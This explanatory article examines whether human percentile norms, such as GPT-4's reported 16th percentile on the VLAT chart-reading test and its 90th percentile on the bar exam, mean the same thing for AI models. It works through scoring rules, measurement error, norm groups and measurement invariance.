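# Human percentile norms for AI models: the VLAT and measurement invariance

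## The VLAT and what a percentile on it means

The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) is a multiple-choice test of how well a person reads charts. Sukwon Lee, Sung-Hee Kim and Bum Chul Kwon published it in 2017 for people with no special training in data. Each of its 53 items consists of a chart and a question about it. The VLAT is the most widely adopted test of its kind, according to *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (2026). Since 2024, researchers have also given it to AI models.

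Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, tested GPT-4, a model from OpenAI that accepts images as well as text. They concluded that its score put its visualization literacy "around the 16th percentile of humans". They ran the test in January and February 2024 and the model is old by now, but later papers still quote the figure, and anyone can make the same kind of claim about a newer model. The reasoning behind it has three steps:

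1. GPT-4 got a certain score on the VLAT.
2. About 16 percent of people got a lower score.
3. So GPT-4 reads charts better than about 16 percent of people do, and worse than most of the rest.

Steps 1 and 2 concern only scores. Step 3 concerns an ability, and it assumes that a given score reflects the same amount of chart-reading ability in a model as in a person. The test's developers and others have gathered some evidence for the same assumption about two people.

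### How Lee, Kim and Kwon built the test

Psychologists call the ability or trait a test is meant to measure its *construct*. Lee, Kim and Kwon defined the VLAT's construct as the skill of reading and interpreting data in visual form and extracting information from it. Nobody can observe this skill directly, so test theory treats it as a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity that varies from person to person and is estimated from their right and wrong answers.

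The test grew out of Lee's doctoral work at Purdue University. In *Investigation of Visualization Literacy*, Lee first watched people think aloud about unfamiliar types of charts, then turned to measuring visualization literacy. The test's development followed a procedure from educational testing. *Development on Korean Visualization Literacy Assessment Test(K-VLAT) and Research Trend Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2021) lists six stages: drawing up a blueprint of the contents, writing items, having experts review them, trying them out on test takers and analyzing each item statistically, choosing the final items, and estimating reliability.

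For the blueprint, Lee, Kim and Kwon surveyed the charts in news outlets and school curricula and chose 12 types: bar charts (plain, stacked, and stacked to 100 percent), area charts (plain and stacked), line charts, pie charts, histograms, scatterplots, bubble charts, choropleth maps (which shade each region by its value) and treemaps (nested rectangles sized by value). They combined these with eight tasks: retrieving a value, finding an extreme, finding an anomaly, comparing values, determining a range, finding a trend or correlation, characterizing a distribution and finding clusters. The test has seven items each on scatterplots and bubble charts, together over a quarter of the total, but only three each on pie charts, histograms and treemaps.

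The bar chart shows average internet speeds in Asian countries. One of its items is "What is the average internet speed in Japan?" To answer, a person finds Japan's bar, follows its top across to the axis and picks the matching option. Another item is to count the countries with slower internet than Thailand, which requires comparing bar heights but not reading exact values. The pie chart has a true-false item on whether Apple's share of the smartphone market is larger than Huawei's. In *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments*, Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025) report that 16 of the 53 items are true-false, 3 have three options and 34 have four.

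The charts use real data, so a person may already know something about the subject. Kim and Kim addressed a related problem in the Korean version by reworking three of the 12 charts. They replaced a map of the United States, American place names and girls' names, because unfamiliar names might affect the results of Korean test takers who read charts well.

Five visualization experts reviewed the items. Their agreement was measured with the content validity ratio, (n − N/2) / (N/2), where n is the number of the N experts who call an item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. In *Mini-VLAT*, Pandey and Ottley (2023) later asked their own panel of five experts to rate the finished test. This panel was less favorable, and 17 of the 53 items scored below zero, which means that at most two of the five experts thought each of those items essential. This is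 a mild objection, because an item can be inessential and still measure chart reading, and five is a small panel.

The tryout had 191 participants. Brockbank and colleagues give the original sample as 46, but the data that the VLAT's developers shared with Pandey and Ottley cover 191 people, and *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026) also gives 191. The participants were online workers in the United States who spoke English natively and had an approval rate of at least 95 percent on earlier tasks. Pandey and Ottley applied the same requirements when they repeated the study. Each item had a 25-second limit, so the whole test took at most about 22 minutes.

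Test developers use the answers from a tryout to compute two numbers for every item. *Difficulty* is based on how many people get the item right. By this measure, the VLAT has 17 easy items, 19 moderate ones and 17 hard ones. *Discrimination* is how well the item separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. It can be measured as the correlation between getting the item right and the total score. When Pandey and Ottley repeated the test with 199 people, the highest correlation was 0.59, for an item on the price range of oil over a year. The correlation for the item about Thailand was 0.03, so getting it right has almost no connection with how a person does on the other 52.

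*Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. Lee, Kim and Kwon estimated it at 0.76 using coefficient omega, which depends on how consistently the items vary together. About a quarter of the variance in people's scores is therefore measurement error, such as lucky guesses and lapses of attention.

### The corrected score

The number of right answers is the raw score. The VLAT's authors did not want to reward guessing, so they told people to skip an item rather than guess, and they subtracted something for each wrong answer. If R is the number of right answers and k the number of options on an item, then

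corrected score = R − the sum of 1/(k − 1) over all wrong answers.

A wrong answer subtracts 1 point on a true-false item, 1/2 on an item with three options and 1/3 on an item with four. A skipped item subtracts nothing. If someone gets three of six items right, answers one true-false item and one four-option item incorrectly, and skips the last, the corrected score is 3 − 1 − 1/3, or about 1.67.

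The penalty for a wrong answer is set so that random guessing gains nothing on average. On a four-option item, a guesser has a one in four chance of gaining a point and a three in four chance of losing a third of a point. Someone who guessed on all 53 items would get 17.5 right on average and end with a corrected score near 0. Corrected scores can range from about −28.8 to 53. Bendeck and Stasko give a mean of 28.82 and a standard deviation of 8.16 for the human score distribution.

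The rule is fair to blind guessers, but few people guess blindly. A person who rules out two of four options and then picks between the other two gains a third of a point on average, despite the penalty. Two people who read charts equally well can therefore get different scores because one followed the instruction to skip and the other guessed. The penalty also depends on the kind of item, so ten wrong answers can subtract anywhere from 3.3 to 10 points.

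### From a score to a place among people

A corrected score of 33 means little without a *norm group*, the people whose scores it is compared with. The *percentile rank* of a score is the percentage of the norm group that scored below it. If every member's score is available, one can find the percentile rank by counting.

When only the mean and the standard deviation are available, there is a detour through the *standard score*, the distance of a score from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

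z = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

For a person with a corrected score of 33, this gives (33 − 28.82) / 8.16, or 0.51. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 70 percent of people score lower, so the person is at the 70th percentile. That assumption is plausible. In *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy*, Cui, Ge and colleagues estimated the latent trait of each person in the VLAT's tryout data and found an approximately normal distribution. But trait estimates and corrected scores are different quantities, and one may be closer to normal than the other.

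Measurement error can shift a person's percentile considerably. The typical error in a single person's score is the standard deviation times the square root of one minus the reliability. If the reliability of 0.76 holds for corrected scores, that is 8.16 × √0.24, or about 4 points. The person who scored 33 could easily have scored 29 (51st percentile) or 37 (84th percentile) on another day.

A percentile is a *norm-referenced* score: it gives the taker's place among people. A *criterion-referenced* score describes what the taker can do against a standard set beforehand, such as reading a bar's height to the nearest gridline nine times out of ten. Neither score can be calculated from the other. Verma and Fan (2025), in *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations*, mixed the VLAT's items with those of four other tests and gave each of several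 hundred American adults a sample, with up to 60 seconds per item. On average, people answered the VLAT's items correctly 64 percent of the time. An average reader of charts therefore misses about one item in three, which the 50th percentile alone doesn't show.

The percentile also depends on the norm group, so "the 16th percentile of humans" means the 16th percentile of a particular group of people. Brockbank and colleagues gave the VLAT and a second test of graph reading to 1,113 people in the United States, some university students and some from a demographically representative sample of adults, and found that those who had taken more mathematics courses scored higher. A corrected score of 33 would be at a lower percentile among mathematics students than among the original 191 workers.

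### What the evidence from people supports

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, such as patience or command of English. A test has *validity* if it measures what its makers intended. Researchers usually check this by seeing whether its scores correlate with other things that should accompany the construct.

The VLAT does reasonably well on checks of validity and reliability. In *The correlation between users' cognitive characteristics and visualization literacy*, Lee, Kwon, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested 178 people on a 41-item version, which left out the 12 items that discriminated worst. Scores correlated with numeracy, as one would expect since most charts show numbers, and with "need for cognition", which is roughly a person's taste for effortful thinking. They found no such correlation with whether people describe themselves as visual or verbal thinkers. The VLAT's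 developers also tested whether high scorers are quicker to learn an unfamiliar kind of chart, the parallel coordinates plot, and found a strong positive correlation. In the study by Brockbank and colleagues, people who did well on the VLAT generally did well on the second test too, although that test was organized around different skills. Cui and colleagues built a 27-item version that adapts to the taker's answers, and people's scores on two occasions agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.98.

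It is less clear what exactly the score measures. The VLAT's blueprint sorts items by chart type, such as map or histogram, and by task type, such as spotting trends or retrieving values, but these categories capture little of what makes items hard for people. Brockbank and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden dimensions that best predict who misses which items. The dimensions they found predicted people's errors much better than chart types or task types did, and did not coincide with either. Verma and Fan studied the difficulty of 230 items from five tests and found it highly repeatable, with the results from one half of the participants accounting for 91 percent of the variation in the other half. Yet the chart type, the task type and the test an item came from together explained only about 13 percent of the variation in performance.

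Another complaint is that the test is narrow. In *An Autoethnography on Visualization Literacy*, Ge, Cabouat, Kwon and colleagues describe visualization literacy as a complex and fluid construct, and they criticize existing tests for concentrating on only some of the tasks it involves.

None of this does much harm when the aim is to rank people, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who retrieves values accurately usually compares them well too, and is likely to have the arithmetic and schooling that go with both. The total score can therefore rank people sensibly even if nobody knows which skills produced it. The correlations with numeracy and with learning a new chart reflect how these abilities occur together in people. A different kind of test taker, such as an AI model, might have some of these skills without the others, and its total of 33 could then reflect a mixture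 of strengths and weaknesses that no person with that total has. For the percentile to mean the same thing for a model as for a person, the test needs measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to.

### The Mini-VLAT

The VLAT takes 22 minutes, which is long for a study that is mainly about something else. Pandey and Ottley therefore shortened it to the Mini-VLAT, which has 12 items, one for each chart type, and takes about five minutes. For each chart type, they looked for an item that correlated well with the total score and that a majority of their experts considered essential. They then redrew the charts with newer data and colors that colorblind people can distinguish. They also replaced a chart of approval ratings for American political parties with one of Olympic medals, because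 people's party loyalties might affect their answers.

The Mini-VLAT has a reliability of 0.72, not far below the VLAT's. Thirty people took both tests, and their scores correlated at 0.75. Among 27 other people, Mini-VLAT scores correlated at 0.62 with scores on a test of parallel coordinates plots, taken after a short tutorial. Pandey and Ottley regard the Mini-VLAT as a suitable substitute for the VLAT, and it probably is for comparing groups in an experiment. But a correlation of 0.75 means one score accounts for only a little over half of the variance in the other, and that figure is uncertain with a sample of 30. A person at the 30th percentile on the Mini-VLAT may well be at a different percentile on the VLAT.

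### How a model takes the test

A *vision-language model* is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the common design, one part of the model cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these lists along with the words of the request and produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. The version of GPT-4 that Bendeck and Stasko used was an early commercial example. Pandey and Ottley (2025) later compared GPT-4 with Claude, Gemini and Llama in *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*.

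A researcher gives such a model a VLAT item by sending it the picture of the chart and the text of the question. Bendeck and Stasko did this through OpenAI's programming interface, sending each item in a separate request so that no answer could influence the next. Each request began with instructions adapted from the human test, including advice to reply "Omit" rather than guess, and then gave the question and a list of answer options separated by semicolons. GPT-4 replied in text, and Bendeck and Stasko scored the replies under the VLAT's rule, with the same penalty for wrong answers that applies to people.

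## From a model's score to a human percentile

GPT-4 answered 28 of the VLAT's 53 items correctly, omitted 9 and got 16 wrong. Its corrected score was 19.67, so the wrong answers lowered its score by 8.33 points. A wrong answer loses 1 point on a true-false item, 1/2 on an item with three options and 1/3 on an item with four. Only four true-false items, two with three options and ten with four would give that total from 16 wrong answers.

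To compare this score with people's, Bendeck and Stasko used the human mean of 28.82 and standard deviation of 8.16. The standard score is

z = (19.67 − 28.82) / 8.16 = −1.12.

On a normal curve, 13 percent of people fall below this point, so GPT-4 was at the 13th percentile, not the 16th. The 16th percentile corresponds to a score exactly one standard deviation below the mean, which would be 20.66. Bendeck and Stasko describe GPT-4's score as "just outside of one standard deviation below the human mean", so they probably used the percentile for exactly one standard deviation. This small error matters less than other choices in the calculation.

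GPT-4 and the human norm group were scored differently. Bendeck and Stasko ran the whole test three times because GPT-4 can answer the same request differently, even at the setting that makes its replies most repeatable. They counted an item as right only if all three answers were right, as omitted only if GPT-4 omitted it all three times, and as wrong otherwise. They wanted to penalize inconsistency, which is reasonable, but the people in the norm group took the test only once and so faced no such penalty.

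The rule can only lower a score. Suppose GPT-4 got a four-option item right in two runs and wrong in the third. Scored separately, the three runs would average 0.56 points, but the rule gives the item −0.33. If four of the ten four-option items that counted as wrong were like this, GPT-4's single runs would have averaged about 23.2, which is the 25th percentile.

### How precise the rank is

Changing one four-option item from right to wrong lowers the score by 1.33 points, the lost point plus the penalty. Near the human mean, where scores are most crowded, that is a drop of about 6.5 percentile points. A true-false item lowers the score by 2 points, or nearly 10 percentile points. The effect is smaller near GPT-4's score of 19.67 because fewer people score there, but one more or one fewer four-option item correct would still have put GPT-4 at the 17th or the 10th percentile. The published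 and recalculated ranks differ by less than the effect of one item.

If GPT-4 had guessed blindly on the nine items it omitted, the penalty for wrong answers would have kept its expected score the same. But the total score from nine guesses on four-option items has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so ordinary luck would have left GPT-4 anywhere from the 9th to the 18th percentile.

Measurement error is larger than either of these effects. With the VLAT's reliability of 0.76, the standard error of a person's score is about 4 points. The range within one standard error of 19.67 is 15.7 to 23.7, or the 5th to the 26th percentile. A 95 percent interval, about two standard errors on each side, runs from the 2nd to the 44th percentile. A person with this score is very probably below average at reading charts, but the test is too imprecise to show much more than that.

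Cui and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.98 when people took their adaptive version of the VLAT twice. They calculated it with a model that first sets aside the measurement error in each score, so it describes how stable people's ability is over a week or so, not how accurately one sitting measures it. It therefore doesn't justify using a much smaller error of about 1.2 points, which is what a reliability of 0.98 would imply. The coefficient is also imprecise, since they had only 47 people and the 95 percent interval ran from 0.87 to 1.00. For a companion test on misleading charts, they report a coefficient of 0.98 with measurement error set aside and 0.77 with it left in.

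A standard error estimated from people may not apply to a model. A model has no lapses of attention, but its score still depends on which 53 questions the developers wrote. One can estimate this error from the model's own results by treating the items as a random sample from a larger pool. GPT-4 earned an average of 0.37 points per item, with a standard deviation of 0.71 across items. Over 53 items, that gives a standard error of about 5.2 points for the total score, and a range from the 4th to the 31st percentile. This range is probably too wide for a percentile rank, because a harder set of questions would have lowered people's scores too, and because Lee, Kim and Kwon chose the items to fit a blueprint instead of drawing them at random. Still, the estimate does not suggest that GPT-4's score is more precise than a person's.

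When a person scores far from the mean, part of the distance is usually luck, so a psychologist who wants the best estimate of the person's error-free score moves the observed score back toward the mean. For a person who scored 19.67, the estimate is 28.82 − 0.76 × 9.15, or about 21.9. This adjustment assumes that the person belongs to the group that supplied the mean. GPT-4 doesn't belong to that group, so nothing justifies moving its score toward the human average.

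### The top of the scale

At the other end of the scale, the VLAT can't distinguish a model that can just manage every item from one that could answer far harder questions, because both score 53 and get the same rank. That perfect score has a standard score of only (53 − 28.82) / 8.16, or 2.96. On the normal curve, about one person in 650 would score higher, which is impossible on a 53-item test.

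The norm group's size also limits how precisely anyone can rank a high score. In a group of 191, each person accounts for about half a percentile point. When Pandey and Ottley repeated the VLAT with 199 people, the best corrected score was 48.33, so models scoring 49 and 53 would both have beaten everyone. Even if nobody in a sample of 199 reaches a score, up to about 1.5 percent of people in general could still reach it. A claim that a model is at the 99.9th percentile would therefore be based on the tail of an assumed curve rather than on observed scores.

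The estimated share of people above a perfect score of 53 depends heavily on the standard deviation. Pandey and Ottley's sample had a mean of 28.13 and a standard deviation of 10.05, and on a normal curve with those values, about one person in 150 would be above 53. The two groups have almost the same mean, but their estimated shares differ by a factor of four.

Under Cui and colleagues' formulas, ability estimates become less precise near the top of the scale. They define an item's *information* about a test taker as a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the taker's chance of getting it right and a is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger takers. An item is most informative when p is one half and provides almost no information when p is close to 1. The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If all 53 items had a equal to 1,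 a taker with a 50 percent chance on each would have a standard error of 0.27, on a scale where people's abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. For a taker with a 95 percent chance on each, it would be 0.63. That taker's score hardly varies from one sitting to the next, but a difference of one or two items can correspond to a large difference in ability.

A ceiling can also make a perfect result look worse than it is. GPT-4 got the highest possible grade, 5 out of 5, in Advanced Placement Biology, an exam that American high school students take for college credit. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists this as the 85th percentile, which is the highest rank possible on that exam because 15 percent of students get a 5 and a percentile rank counts only those who did worse.

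### Other norm groups

All these calculations take the original norm group as given. Pandey and Ottley repeated the original study's conditions, so their 199 participants are a very close substitute for that group. GPT-4's score of 19.67 is at the 20th percentile among them. A low score is less unusual in this group because its average was slightly lower and its scores were more spread out than in the original group.

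Pandey and Ottley also gave the full VLAT to another 30 people, who took the Mini-VLAT in the same session. Their mean was 23.3 and their standard deviation 13.5, which would put GPT-4 at the 39th percentile among them. Thirty people are too few for a norm group, since the mean alone has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Brockbank and colleagues tested a much larger group. They recruited 1,176 people and kept 1,113 after exclusions. Of these, 714 came from the student study pool at the University of California, San Diego, and 399 were adults recruited online to match the United States population in age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone took the VLAT and a 13-item test of graph reading by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, in random order and with no time limit, and could skip any multiple-choice question. On average, people answered 74.6 percent of the VLAT's items correctly, with a standard deviation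 of 15.1 percentage points. GPT-4 answered 28 of 53 items correctly, or 52.8 percent, which is a standard score of −1.44 and about the 7th percentile.

| Norm group | People | Mean (standard deviation) | GPT-4's score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original norms | 191 | 28.82 (8.16) | 19.67 | 13th |
| Pandey and Ottley, repeat of the VLAT | 199 | 28.13 (10.05) | 19.67 | 20th |
| Pandey and Ottley, VLAT and Mini-VLAT together | 30 | 23.3 (13.5) | 19.67 | 39th |
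| Brockbank and colleagues | 1,113 | 74.6% (15.1) | 52.8% | 7th |

The last row needs some caution because it uses the percentage of right answers, with no penalty for wrong ones. GPT-4 was instructed to omit items instead of guessing, but its nine omissions count as wrong there. If all nine items had four options, guessing would have added 2.25 right answers on average and moved GPT-4 to the 12th percentile. Scoring matters less in Pandey and Ottley's large sample, where GPT-4 is at the 17th percentile on raw scores and the 20th on corrected ones.

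The normal curve is also a poor fit for this group. On the two tests combined, people got 75.7 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of 14.0, and scores ranged from 3 to 97 percent. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation would put about 46 of the 1,113 people above 100 percent and would almost never produce a score as low as 3 percent. The real scores must have a longer tail on the low side. A beta distribution, which can't go beyond 0 or 100 percent, would put GPT-4 at about the 10th percentile of the VLAT scores, given the same mean and standard deviation. The best method would be to count the people who scored below 28 directly, which is possible because Brockbank and colleagues have published their data.

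People did better here than in Pandey and Ottley's study, where the average was 35 items out of 53, or 66 percent. The lack of a time limit is one likely reason. In *Testing the Test* (Öney, Abdelaal and colleagues, 2024), all seven experts interviewed about the Mini-VLAT thought 25 seconds per question was too short. But the two studies also recruited different people, and nobody can tell from these averages how much each difference contributed. Ge and colleagues, including Kwon, one of the VLAT's developers, warn more generally that tests of visualization literacy "may not replicate across contexts".

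A model's percentile depends on which people it is compared with, even within one study, and the group with more relevant education may not be the one that scores higher. Brockbank and colleagues' representative sample of American adults got 78.6 percent of the combined questions right, and the university sample got 73.9 percent, although the students had taken more mathematics. About 72 percent of the students had taken all three of the courses the researchers asked about (algebra, calculus and statistics), compared with 27 percent of the representative sample. Overall, people who had taken more mathematics did score higher, from a predicted 65.1 percent for those with none of the courses to 77.1 percent for those with all three. The students may have made less effort, but the study doesn't settle this. An average member of the representative sample would be at about the 63rd percentile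 among the students.

The two samples found largely the same questions hard, with a correlation of 0.96 between their results on individual items. This suggests that the test works in much the same way for both groups, even though one does better on it, which is reassuring for comparisons between groups of people.

### One score from several skills

A percentile also depends on the choice of test. In Brockbank and colleagues' data, people's scores on the VLAT and the second graph test had a correlation of 0.56. Someone at the 10th percentile on the VLAT would, on average, be at about the 24th on the other test, with wide scatter. Part of the gap comes from measurement error, which weakens any correlation. The rest presumably reflects differences in what the tests require. For instance, people have to fill in their own answers to most questions on the second test, while every VLAT item has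 options to choose from.

Brockbank and colleagues' factor analysis, which looked for the hidden dimensions (or *factors*) behind people's mistakes, covered the 66 questions of both tests. Its model is

X − µ = LF + ε.

Here X contains each person's result on each question, and µ is the average result on each question. L contains the *loadings*, which describe how strongly each question depends on each factor. F contains each person's level on each factor, and ε is the part of the results that the factors don't explain.

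The researchers then compared four versions of this model. In three, they fixed the loadings in advance by a known category: a question's test, question type, or chart type. In the fourth, they estimated the loadings from the data. Three or four factors scored best on a statistical criterion that penalizes extra factors, and they used four. They measured how badly each version predicted individual people's answers, testing the fourth on people whose data had not been used to estimate its loadings.

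| Version of the model | Factors | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| By test | 2 | 11.52 |
| By question type | 11 | 9.62 |
| By chart type | 13 | 5.07 |
| Estimated from the data | 4 | 0.93 |

The comparison somewhat favors the estimated version, because its loadings could take any value, while in the other three versions each question either belonged fully to a category or not at all. But the gap between 5.07 and 0.93 is large. One of the four estimated factors seems to combine scatterplots and bubble charts, which look alike. Brockbank and colleagues could not find a clear common feature in any of the other three factors.

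The total score behind a percentile therefore weights each skill by the number of questions on it. If Lee, Kim and Kwon had written three items each on scatterplots and bubble charts instead of seven, someone weak on the factor behind those charts but strong elsewhere would rank higher without reading charts any better. The shift would be small for most people but could be large for a test taker with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses.

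### The bar exam

GPT-4's best-known percentile is its rank on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many American states use. The exam has a multiple-choice half and an essay half, each worth 200 points. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The company's website described this as the top 10 percent of test takers.

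Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the 90th percentile that OpenAI reported without citing a source. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The most likely basis was a chart from the February Illinois bar exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, there were 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. February candidates also score lower, with a median of about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

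Martínez compared the same score, 298, with different groups of test-takers. It is at the 68th percentile on the Illinois chart for July. July candidates include people who have failed before, so Martínez estimated a separate distribution for first-timers. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8 in official data, and examiners scale the essays to match, so their mean for the whole exam is about 287.6. Martínez estimated the standard deviation from the passing score and the share of first-time candidates in New York who reach it, assuming a normal curve. On that curve, 298 is at the 62nd percentile.

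A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would want a comparison with people who passed. Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common passing score, which excludes about 31 percent of first-timers and leaves 69 percent. About 62 percent of all first-timers scored below GPT-4's 298, so 62 − 31 = 31 percent passed with a lower score than GPT-4. That is 31/69 of those who passed, or about 45 percent, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile among them. In the abstract, Martínez gives the 48th percentile instead, which matches the paper's value for a score of 300.

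| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lower two rows depend on several assumptions, including the normal curve and a standard deviation from a single state, so their exact values are uncertain. The direction is fairly certain, because every group that Martínez tried as an alternative to the February candidates gave GPT-4 a lower rank. The drop from the 90th to the 68th percentile does not depend on these assumptions, since it comes from reading a July chart instead of a February one.

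The table also shows that a single overall rank can hide large differences between sections, since among people who passed, GPT-4 was well above the middle on multiple choice and near the bottom on essays. The essay score is less reliable, because the researchers who graded the essays compared them with Maryland sample answers whose own marks are unknown, and did so without the official marking guidelines or the training that bar examiners receive. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score, but found that a better prompt alone could raise GPT-4 from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half.

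Ordinary good practice could fix most of these problems. A researcher could score a model's runs one at a time, report an interval instead of a single rank, use harder questions, and test a large, clearly described group of people under the model's own conditions. None of this requires knowing how a model reads a chart or reasons about a legal case. It also doesn't address measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in everyone who takes it. A lack of invariance and a wrong or unstable percentile are separate problems, and either can occur without the other.

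## What measurement invariance requires

In symbols, measurement invariance is the condition that

f(X | θ, g) = f(X | θ).

Here θ (theta) is a test taker's level of the trait, g is the group, X is the list of that test taker's answers, and f gives the probability of each possible list. The vertical bar means "given". If you know how well a test taker reads charts, learning whether it is a person or an AI model should not change your prediction for any of the 53 answers on the VLAT.

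Measurement invariance allows groups to differ in ability. People who have taken more mathematics, for example, score higher on the VLAT. This difference would violate invariance only if two people who read charts equally well had different chances of answering some item correctly because one had taken more mathematics.

The definition grew out of research on unfair test questions. In 1980, Frederic Lord defined an unbiased item as one that test takers of equal ability are equally likely to get right, whatever their group. Gideon Mellenbergh generalized this definition in 1989, and Meredith (1993) adopted the general form and worked out its consequences in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. In 1992, Meredith and Roger Millsap had used a different definition, which requires the link between trait and answers to be the same in every subgroup that could be selected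 from a population. The two definitions are equivalent if the number of groups is finite.

Invariance concerns a particular way of dividing test takers into groups. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not between age groups within each sex. Similarly, a test could be invariant between people and one family of AI models but not between people and another family.

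Meredith's definition also starts from a "parent population" for which the test is an appropriate measure of the trait, an idea Meredith calls "slippery at best". Whether AI models belong in such a population is disputed. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to language models and treats invariance as necessary for comparing their scores with people's.

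*Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) distinguishes a latent variable, which is a statistical quantity estimated from answers, from a construct, which is a theoretical idea about people. Measurement invariance concerns the latent variable. It is not a sufficient condition, because someone still has to argue that the latent variable represents the construct.

### Four levels of invariance

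Researchers often test invariance with a factor model, which treats each score as a straight-line function of the trait:

x = τ + λθ + ε.

Here x is a test taker's score on one item or one group of items. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when θ is 0. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points each extra unit of θ adds, and ε (epsilon) is error, which averages zero. Psychologists add the requirements for invariance one at a time, and each allows a further kind of comparison.

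| Level | What has to be the same in both groups | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which factors | Whether both groups' answers depend on the same set of skills |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings λ | Differences in the trait within each group, and its correlations with other things |
| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts τ | Levels of the trait, such as group averages |
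| Strict | Also the error variances | Observed scores, including percentile ranks |

Wu and colleagues illustrate the middle two levels with an imaginary mathematics item for American and Japanese students. If error is ignored, a student's estimated trait level is θ = (x − τ) / λ. Suppose the intercept is 0 in both countries, but the loading is 1 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan. A score of 2 then corresponds to a trait level of 2 for an American student and 4 for a Japanese student. A one-point difference in score also reflects twice as large a difference in trait level between two Japanese students as between two American students.

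Now suppose the loadings are both 1, but the intercept is 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan. Every Japanese student gets two extra points, so a score of 5 corresponds to a trait level of 3 for an American student and 1 for a Japanese student. Adding the same number of points to everyone's score in a group doesn't change the correlations between items, so researchers have to model the average scores as well to detect the problem.

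Wu and colleagues then tested real data from TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics. They used eighth-grade results from 1999 for seven countries, with scores in five areas such as algebra and geometry, and compared all 21 pairs of countries. Every pair had the same structure and 19 also had equal loadings, but only seven had equal intercepts. Those seven also had equal error variances, and the researchers had classed all of them as culturally similar pairs, such as Australia and Canada. None of the 12 pairs from different cultures, such as the United States and Japan, had equal intercepts.

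These counts depend partly on the criterion. Wu and colleagues rejected a level of invariance if it lowered a fit index (1 is a perfect fit) by more than 0.01. The traditional chi-squared test would have rejected equal intercepts for all 21 pairs, because in large samples it detects even trivial differences. But the failures between cultures were not trivial, as the index fell by 0.03 to 0.10 in the ten such pairs that reached the test of intercepts. Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings of countries are meaningful only if somebody has demonstrated invariance.

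### Why a percentile also depends on error

A percentile rank compares levels, because it puts a model above some people and below others. This comparison requires equal intercepts as well as equal structure and loadings. Error variances also matter, because the rank comes from a distribution of observed scores, which contain some error.

Measurement error that averages zero can still affect a comparison. Suppose two equally qualified job applicants would each score 4 points below the pass mark on average. An applicant whose score has a standard error of 4 points has a 16 percent chance of passing, while one with a standard error of 2 points has a 2 percent chance. Meredith considers this unfair and argues that strict invariance is essential for anyone who uses tests to make practical decisions.

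Comparing a model's average score over many runs with the scores of people who took the test once also distorts the model's percentile. Luck makes people's observed scores more spread out than their abilities. On the VLAT, observed scores have a standard deviation of 8.16, and with a reliability of 0.76, error-free scores would have a standard deviation of 8.16 × √0.76, or 7.11. A model that averaged 19.67 over a very large number of runs would be at the 13th percentile of people's observed scores, but at the 10th percentile of their error-free scores. At the top of the scale, the mismatch makes a model look worse than it is, so a model that was better than 90 percent of people would be at only the 87th percentile of their observed scores.

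The error-free comparison goes slightly too far, because averaging over runs removes only the variation between runs. The VLAT's reliability coefficient also counts as error any lasting quirk in how a test taker handles a particular item, which averaging doesn't remove. The best rank for the model that averaged 19.67 is therefore between the 10th and 13th percentiles. Scoring runs one at a time helps, but a model that gives almost the same answers every time still has less error than a person.

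Many researchers consider strict invariance unnecessary. They argue that unequal error variances only show that a test is less reliable in one group, and that the factor model already separates the trait from the error. Wu and colleagues disagree, because the error term may include systematic influences, such as a topic that schools teach in one country but not in another. They cite a 2000 review by Vandenberg and Lance, in which 99 percent of studies had tested loadings, 49 percent error variances and 12 percent intercepts. The argument for ignoring error variances doesn't apply to a percentile of observed scores, because those scores still contain the error.

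### Right and wrong answers

A straight line is a poor description of a VLAT item, which (leaving omissions aside) a test taker gets either right or wrong. For high or low enough values of θ, the line would predict a chance above 1 or below 0. Test theory therefore uses an S-shaped *item response function*, a curve that gives the probability of a right answer at each level of the trait. A common version is the two-parameter logistic curve:

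P(right | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the trait level at which a test taker has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The slope a determines how steeply that chance rises around b. If a = 1 and b = 0, the chance is 27 percent at θ = −1, 50 percent at θ = 0 and 73 percent at θ = 1. On a harder item with the same slope and b = 2, a test taker at θ = 0 has a 12 percent chance.

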